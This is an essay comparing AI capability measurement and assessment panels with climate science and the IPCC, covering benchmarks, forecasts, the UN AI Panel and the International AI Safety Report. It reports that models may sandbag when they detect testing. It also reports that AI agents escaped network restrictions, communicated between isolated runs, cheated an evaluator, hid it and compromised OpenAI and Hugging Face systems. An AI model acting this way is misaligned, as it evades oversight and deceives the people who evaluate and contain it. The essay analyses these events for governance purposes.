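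Epoch's estimate for an older model can change even if nobody retests it. Epoch estimates all model capabilities and benchmark difficulties in one calculation, so a new score for one model can change the estimates for others. Ho and colleagues fixed the difficulty and slope of one benchmark to make different runs comparable. The published index instead fixes the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

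*Messier* (2026) is the nearest thing to a reanalysis of AI. It applies one statistical model to a large collection of past test results and obtains a ranking similar to Epoch's without running any new tests. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to keep one scale as benchmarks are added and retired. It first fits a few benchmarks that link older and newer models, then holds them fixed so that new benchmarks with few results can't distort the scale. Weather services do something similar when they run old and new thermometers side by side.

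Full records of past tests may also be useful once the best models all score near 100%. The scores then no longer separate the models, but the ways they reach their answers may still differ. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets out to estimate a new model's capability by comparing transcripts of its behaviour with those of models whose capability researchers already know. This comparison is possible only if someone saved the old transcripts along with the scores.

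### Where the comparison with climate is weakest

A weather model can estimate the wind over an empty stretch of ocean because the laws of physics hold there too. No comparable law connects an AI model's score on one benchmark with its score on another, and the curve in Epoch's formula is just a convenient shape that fits many results. The best candidate for a law is the relation between capability and training computation. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training computation, but the slope ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across three families of Meta's models. Because of this uncertainty, their estimates of how much better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability each year range from no reduction to fiftyfold, with a central estimate of about sixfold.

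Without a theory, it is harder to tell a real trend from one produced by the method. *How to game the METR plot*, an online post, argues that because of the curve METR assumes, a model that solves one more task will almost certainly continue the trend. This seems too strong, because METR's calculation doesn't use release dates and so can't make the points follow a trend over time. But the post is right that much can depend on a few tasks. METR reports that its results are becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as the best models solve most of its tasks.

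Publishing a benchmark can ruin it, whereas publishing a list of weather stations doesn't change the atmosphere. Baack and colleagues note that most popular benchmarks use a fixed, public set of questions. A model may have memorised these in training, and developers can also train a model for the style of a test without using its questions. Replacing the questions regularly helps, but then someone has to rerun the older models to keep the scores comparable. This is the conflict between fixed standards and changing needs that Edwards and his colleagues described in 2013.

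A model may also be able to tell that it is being tested. It might then behave better than in ordinary use, or do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists sandbagging among the worries about GPT-6.2 Astra and finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will like, though this is one observer's judgement. If models do behave this way, a capability score may be only a lower limit on what they can do, and a good safety score may be falsely reassuring. Researchers could check by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, as climate scientists compare a weather station's readings with those of its neighbours, but developers hold most of the records of ordinary use.

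AI companies also hold much of the other evidence. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science* in August 2026, Holz argued that the most important findings about the leading AI systems are also the hardest to verify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies with reporting this, but nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, published the same month, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) objected to companies judging themselves.

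Even outside measurement isn't entirely independent of the developers. Google DeepMind paid for the work behind Epoch's index, and two of the paper's five authors work there, although the public code lets others check the calculation. National weather services share their readings partly because each needs the others' data for its own forecasts, whereas AI developers compete and have much less reason to share.

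### The record of AI forecasts

Weather forecasters make new forecasts every day and learn within days how accurate they were. Most important forecasts about AI cover years, so there are few results to learn from. Kwa and colleagues calculated in March 2025 that, if the trend they had measured continued and applied to real work, AI could within five years automate many software tasks that take people a month. Ho and colleagues found that the best models were gaining 0.55 units of capability a year. They extrapolated this trend to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

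Ho and colleagues also tested their method on past data. A straight line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because of the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They chose that date to make the test hard, so the small error is somewhat encouraging. But this is a single test over a single year, and they ran it after seeing the outcome.

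They also tested an alarm for sudden acceleration on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also went off in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. On the real data, it measured a 1.95-fold speedup in April 2024, just short of the threshold of 2. An alarm like this is useful for deciding where to look more closely, but not for announcing that AI progress has changed pace.

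Long forecasts may also outlast the measuring instrument. METR's chart ended in May 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, about four years before the end of the forecast that Kwa and colleagues made from the same trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to tasks that take a skilled person a working year, or 2,000 hours, but leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours when fitting the line. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes about seven doublings. This would take two and a half years at 131 days per doubling, or a little over three at METR's earlier figure of 165 days. The January 2026 revision therefore moves the date nearly eight months earlier, even assuming the trend continues.

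Agreement between forecasts can also be less informative than it looks. Ho and colleagues converted Epoch's rate of progress into a doubling of the time horizon every four or five months, which is close to METR's 131 days. They used METR's own horizons to make the conversion, so the two figures are not independent.

Shared data can narrow disagreements even if people analyse them differently. Nguyen and Fithian used the same results as METR, so they could trace their different estimates to the shape of a curve between 2 and 30 minutes, and they did not dispute the exponential growth. By contrast, *BRIDGE* (2026) ranks Claude 4.5 Opus above Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch's index puts Gemini first, and the two rankings use both different methods and different benchmarks. *BRIDGE* suggests that the choice of benchmarks is the likely cause, but confirming this would require running both methods on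 the same data.

The larger disputes are harder to settle this way. Nguyen and Fithian mention two well-known 2025 publications that sharply disagree about how fast AI is advancing. *AI 2027* describes AI rapidly taking over AI research and surpassing humans, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will change society over decades, as earlier technologies did. Both sides could accept every point on METR's chart and still disagree, because the chart doesn't show how quickly businesses will adopt AI or how much AI will speed up its own development. To make progress, both sides would have to predict the same measurable quantity, such as the share of a company's research that AI completes without help, and agree in advance on who will measure it.

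## Is the IPCC a good model for assessing AI?

Climate scientists have had many disputes like those about AI, and since 1988 governments have relied on the IPCC to tell them which ones the evidence has settled. For its sixth assessment, which ran from 2015 to 2023, more than 700 authors and thousands of reviewers turned tens of thousands of papers into about 8,000 pages, according to Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026) in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*.

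### What the IPCC does

Governments help to choose the questions, and experts write the report. Scientists, governments and non-governmental organisations can comment on any part of a draft, and the authors have to reply to each of the many thousands of comments. Edwards calls this "doubtless the most inclusive" assessment process ever devised. At the end, representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank.

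A government that has approved a sentence can't easily dispute it later. In the UN climate negotiations, countries usually accept the summary as the official view of the science. But a text that so many people must accept may be too cautious. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the IPCC has been too optimistic about climate impacts for the sake of compromise.

Sometimes, though, the scientists are more cautious than the governments. In 2007 the IPCC's highest model projection for sea-level rise by 2100 was 59 centimetres, which left out any faster melting of Greenland and Antarctica. A Dutch government delegate wanted the authors to estimate how much higher the sea might rise, partly from evidence about the distant past. They would say only that they couldn't give an upper limit. The IPCC didn't publish a plausible upper figure, 2 metres, until 2021. This matters for AI because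 existing models and tests are worst at assessing the risks that worry people most.

Edwards names other drawbacks. The work exhausted many scientists and stalled some careers, and the IPCC had trouble recruiting authors for its long chapters. Its global findings were also hard to use locally. A port manager, for example, needs to know about one stretch of coast, so climate researchers have put much effort into projections for counties and city regions.

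### How the IPCC changed climate science

The IPCC does not run climate models, but its reports gave modellers a reason to compare theirs and a deadline for doing so. In 1990 the World Climate Research Programme approved a project in which different groups ran their atmosphere models for the same years, with the same sea temperatures and carbon dioxide concentrations. Any differences in the results therefore had to come from the models.

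A larger project, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), extended this in 1995 to models that include the oceans. It began with fewer than 20 models and now has more than 100, run by 49 groups. Scientists outside those groups have been able to use the results freely since 2007. Most modelling groups now plan their work around the IPCC's timetable. Edwards credits the IPCC process with making climate modelling more standardised and with producing the Earth System Grid Federation, a network for sharing the data.

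The reports also connected different fields. Economists and energy researchers write scenarios of future emissions, climate modellers calculate the warming, and other scientists use the results to study crops or floods. The groups have to agree on common scenarios for this to work.

Organised comparison has drawbacks. Modelling groups borrow code and ideas from one another, so agreement among 100 models is much weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent. The IPCC also influences what researchers study. Some of its authors point out gaps in the literature and then write the papers that fill them, which is efficient but gives a fairly small group a lot of influence over which questions count as important.

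### Two assessments of AI

After a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a report on the safety of advanced AI. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a new edition in February 2026. For the new edition, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated an adviser, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The advisers gave technical feedback, but the expert writers had full control of the content.

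The UN Panel has a broader task. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) says the Panel must document where scientists disagree as well as where they agree, without prescribing policy. The report came out on 1 July 2026 and covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety. Its main warning is that safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear.

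In September the UN Panel published a brief on a single incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Panel, said in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), that three conditions had coincided: a goal that conflicted with what people intended, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The brief gives no probability for a more serious loss of control.

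| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate science, impacts and ways to limit warming | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Authors | More than 700 in the sixth assessment | More than 100 experts, led by one chair | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
| Role of governments | Help set questions, review drafts, approve the summary | Nominate advisers | Appoint the members through the General Assembly |
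| Pace | Five to seven years | About a year | A year, with briefs in between |
| Evidence | Mainly peer-reviewed research | Published sources, some without peer review | Existing research, plus company disclosures in the September brief |

The UN Panel published its brief about two months after the incident, far faster than the IPCC could have. But the brief depended on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed and on an investigation by METR. Pouget and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the interim version of Bengio's report had no way to include proprietary or classified data. Climate assessors have much less need for such data, because most of the important evidence is public.

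### Would a panel be enough?

Edwards's account of the IPCC is about climate, but it suggests an argument about AI:

1. Governments need a shared account of what AI can do and what risks it poses.
2. The IPCC gave them a shared account of climate change.
3. It could do so because other people had already built the monitoring, the models and the records.
4. AI has these only in part.
5. So a panel alone will not do for AI what the IPCC did for climate.

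Governments don't always need a shared account before they act. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that companies' liability for their own misconduct is already reason enough to act, whatever one thinks about the chance of a catastrophe. This seems right for a single country that wants a company to pay for a break-in. It is less convincing for rules that many countries would have to adopt together, since a government is unlikely to accept burdensome limits to guard against a danger it doesn't believe in.

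The IPCC gave governments a shared account of climate change. It worked best on global questions, such as whether people are warming the planet, and less well on local questions and on dangers that climate models left out.

Only part of the infrastructure came before the IPCC. By 1988 scientists had a century of station readings, the World Weather Watch and several climate models. As early as 1979, a report for the US National Academy of Sciences had used three models to estimate the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. The IPCC's first assessment depended on this existing infrastructure, but later ones also used infrastructure that the IPCC had encouraged others to build. CMIP, for example, did not exist in 1988, and without the IPCC it would probably have come later or stayed smaller. A panel on AI might also encourage others to build infrastructure.

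AI lacks much of what the IPCC started with. Pouget and colleagues wrote that nobody systematically collected or published information about what AI systems could do and how they affected society. Benchmark results have multiplied since then, but developers still control much of the important evidence. According to the UN Panel's brief, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

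For a panel to do what the IPCC did, somebody would have to organise an AI equivalent of CMIP. It could test the leading models on the same tasks with the same setup before each annual report, and publish the results with the test conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 show why the setup has to be the same. The UN Panel wouldn't need to run the tests itself, just as the IPCC doesn't run CMIP.

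Persuading the companies would be harder. Climate modellers had good reasons to take part, because comparison helped them find their own errors and their work appeared in IPCC reports. An AI company that took part would risk revealing weaknesses to its competitors. Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries that would collect companies' data and remove or combine the sensitive parts before sharing it. These intermediaries would be gateways in Edwards's sense, because the companies could keep their own systems and tests. Governments could encourage companies to cooperate by requiring reports and giving some legal protection to those that report honestly. The argument's conclusion therefore holds for a panel that only summarises the literature, but a panel that also creates demand for comparable evidence could gradually make it less true.

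Time may be the biggest obstacle. An essay on research infrastructure in Elephant in the Lab estimates that building one takes 50 to 100 years or more. Climate model comparison started with working models and willing scientists, and it still took 17 years to get from the first project to freely available results. AI could change beyond recognition in much less time.

Some parts of an AI infrastructure could be ready much sooner. METR, for example, could extend its record of time horizons back to 2019 by testing older models. A common format for reporting incidents would need an agreement and a small staff, and a rule that companies keep old models available for testing might need little more. So the objection is a strong argument against expecting a complete system within a few years, but it is also a reason to start with the records that nobody can recreate later.

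Even a good shared account wouldn't guarantee agreement on policy. Edwards draws this lesson from almost thirty years of climate negotiations, which produced a Paris Agreement weaker than many people had hoped. Knowledge that threatens someone's interests also tends to attract rival experts, some with useful criticisms and others looking for reasons to reject it. Two governments could agree on how likely an AI system is to help someone build a weapon and still disagree about banning it, because one expects larger economic benefits. A shared assessment would at least show them that they disagree about values rather than evidence.

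### How close should governments and companies be?

In 2024 Pouget and colleagues argued that no single assessment could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government at once, and proposed two. The UN would produce a broad report every few years on AI's benefits and risks, with governments closely involved, as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists would publish a separate report every year on the risks of the most advanced systems. The OECD, the International Science Council or the network of national AI safety institutes might host it.

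The UN chose a quite different model. Its panel publishes every year, and neither governments nor the UN approve its findings. It is more like the UN's committee on radiation, which Pouget and colleagues considered a poorer model for AI because radiation science is relatively stable and has less to do with economic competition. Independent scientists now produce two yearly reports, neither of which contains any text that governments have approved line by line. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, so agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than if they had different leaders.

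The UN's choice has a good defence. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, AI time horizons would double about 17 times in a six-year assessment cycle. A summary that took years to negotiate would describe systems that nobody used any more. Even a yearly report would be nearly three doublings out of date by the time the next one appeared. Governments can also discuss the findings without approving them. The UN Panel wrote its *Preliminary Report* for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and the next annual report is due for a second one in New York in May 2027. Negotiated text might be more useful on matters that change more slowly, such as how countries should count jobs lost to AI.

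The negotiators who set up the UN Panel disagreed about how much influence governments should have over it. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He writes that developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating its experts, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke argues that the panel needs both scientific credibility, which too much government involvement can damage, and political legitimacy, which it may lose if governments feel shut out.

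Oweke also doubts that the panel can be fully independent of the technology industry, because four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. Those four may understand unpublished work better than any outsider, and they can't outvote the other 36. Clear rules on conflicts of interest would help, but the resolution that created the panel did not specify how it should set its rules or working methods. The IPCC left such rules to a meeting of all its member governments. The panel's dependence on companies for evidence is probably a bigger problem than its membership. A panel with no industry members would still have learned about the Hugging Face incident largely from the companies involved.

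Other critics think the UN Panel's language does too little to hold companies responsible. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the Panel's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", because it mentions neither the people who build the systems nor those people's objectives. The OECD's 2019 definition had referred to "human-defined objectives". Salvaggio fears that governments writing laws will copy the new wording and overlook the developers.

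But Salvaggio quotes a passage in which the panel names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm. A definition only has to settle what counts as AI, and a law can assign responsibility separately, just as a legal definition of a car needn't mention the manufacturer. The OECD itself had dropped "human-defined" from its definition in 2023. Still, Salvaggio is right that official definitions spread. The EU's AI Act borrowed much of the OECD's wording, and a definition is harder to change once several laws depend on it.

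Tucker and colleagues make a similar complaint about the September brief. They think it treats a failure of security and corporate oversight as a mystery about the model, and they object to its statement that agents "willingly" took a risk for the benefit of the group. But the brief explains that such words are shorthand for behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices", and the UN Panel's press release gave neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The two explanations are compatible, because OpenAI was responsible both for the training that produced the agents' behaviour and for the network that failed to contain them. The critics have a better case about emphasis, since the brief spends much more time on alignment and technical controls than on who should pay for the damage.

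### AI tools inside assessments

The IPCC can't keep up with climate research either. Its first assessment cited the equivalent of 60% of the climate studies in Web of Science, a large index of academic journals, and its sixth cited about 15%, according to Al Khourdajie (2025) in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*. The share may have fallen partly because authors chose better papers, but they may also have missed important ones.

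Software can help with the search. Experts label a sample of papers as relevant or irrelevant, and a program trained on those labels ranks the remaining papers for people to check. Other programs group papers by topic, which can reveal places or problems that few researchers have studied. Al Khourdajie wrote in September 2025 that AI tools could not yet judge the quality of a study or weigh conflicting findings. AI has improved a lot since then, so this limit may not last.

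Buck and colleagues argue that the IPCC's value lies partly in the discussions through which hundreds of researchers, and later governments, reach a common view. Even if software wrote an excellent summary in an afternoon, nobody would have argued over it or agreed to stand by it. Rival groups could also produce their own versions from the same papers and accuse the IPCC of ignoring them. If two policymakers asked a chatbot about melting permafrost, they might get slightly different answers, which would weaken the single account that negotiators rely on.

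Buck and colleagues explore four possible futures, including one in which AI agents do much of the searching and drafting and another in which a public backlash makes any use of AI damaging. They don't recommend a ban. In one survey they cite, people whose first language isn't English needed 91% more time to read scientific papers in English, so translation tools could help more of them take part. But any comprehensive IPCC policy on AI needs the consent of all its member governments, which could take a long time.

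A panel on AI would have an additional conflict of interest if it used these tools, because some of the companies it assesses also make them. A model might understate criticism of its own developer, and someone reading only the summary could not tell. The panel could have models from several developers summarise the same studies, and ask people to read a sample in full to catch errors that the models share.
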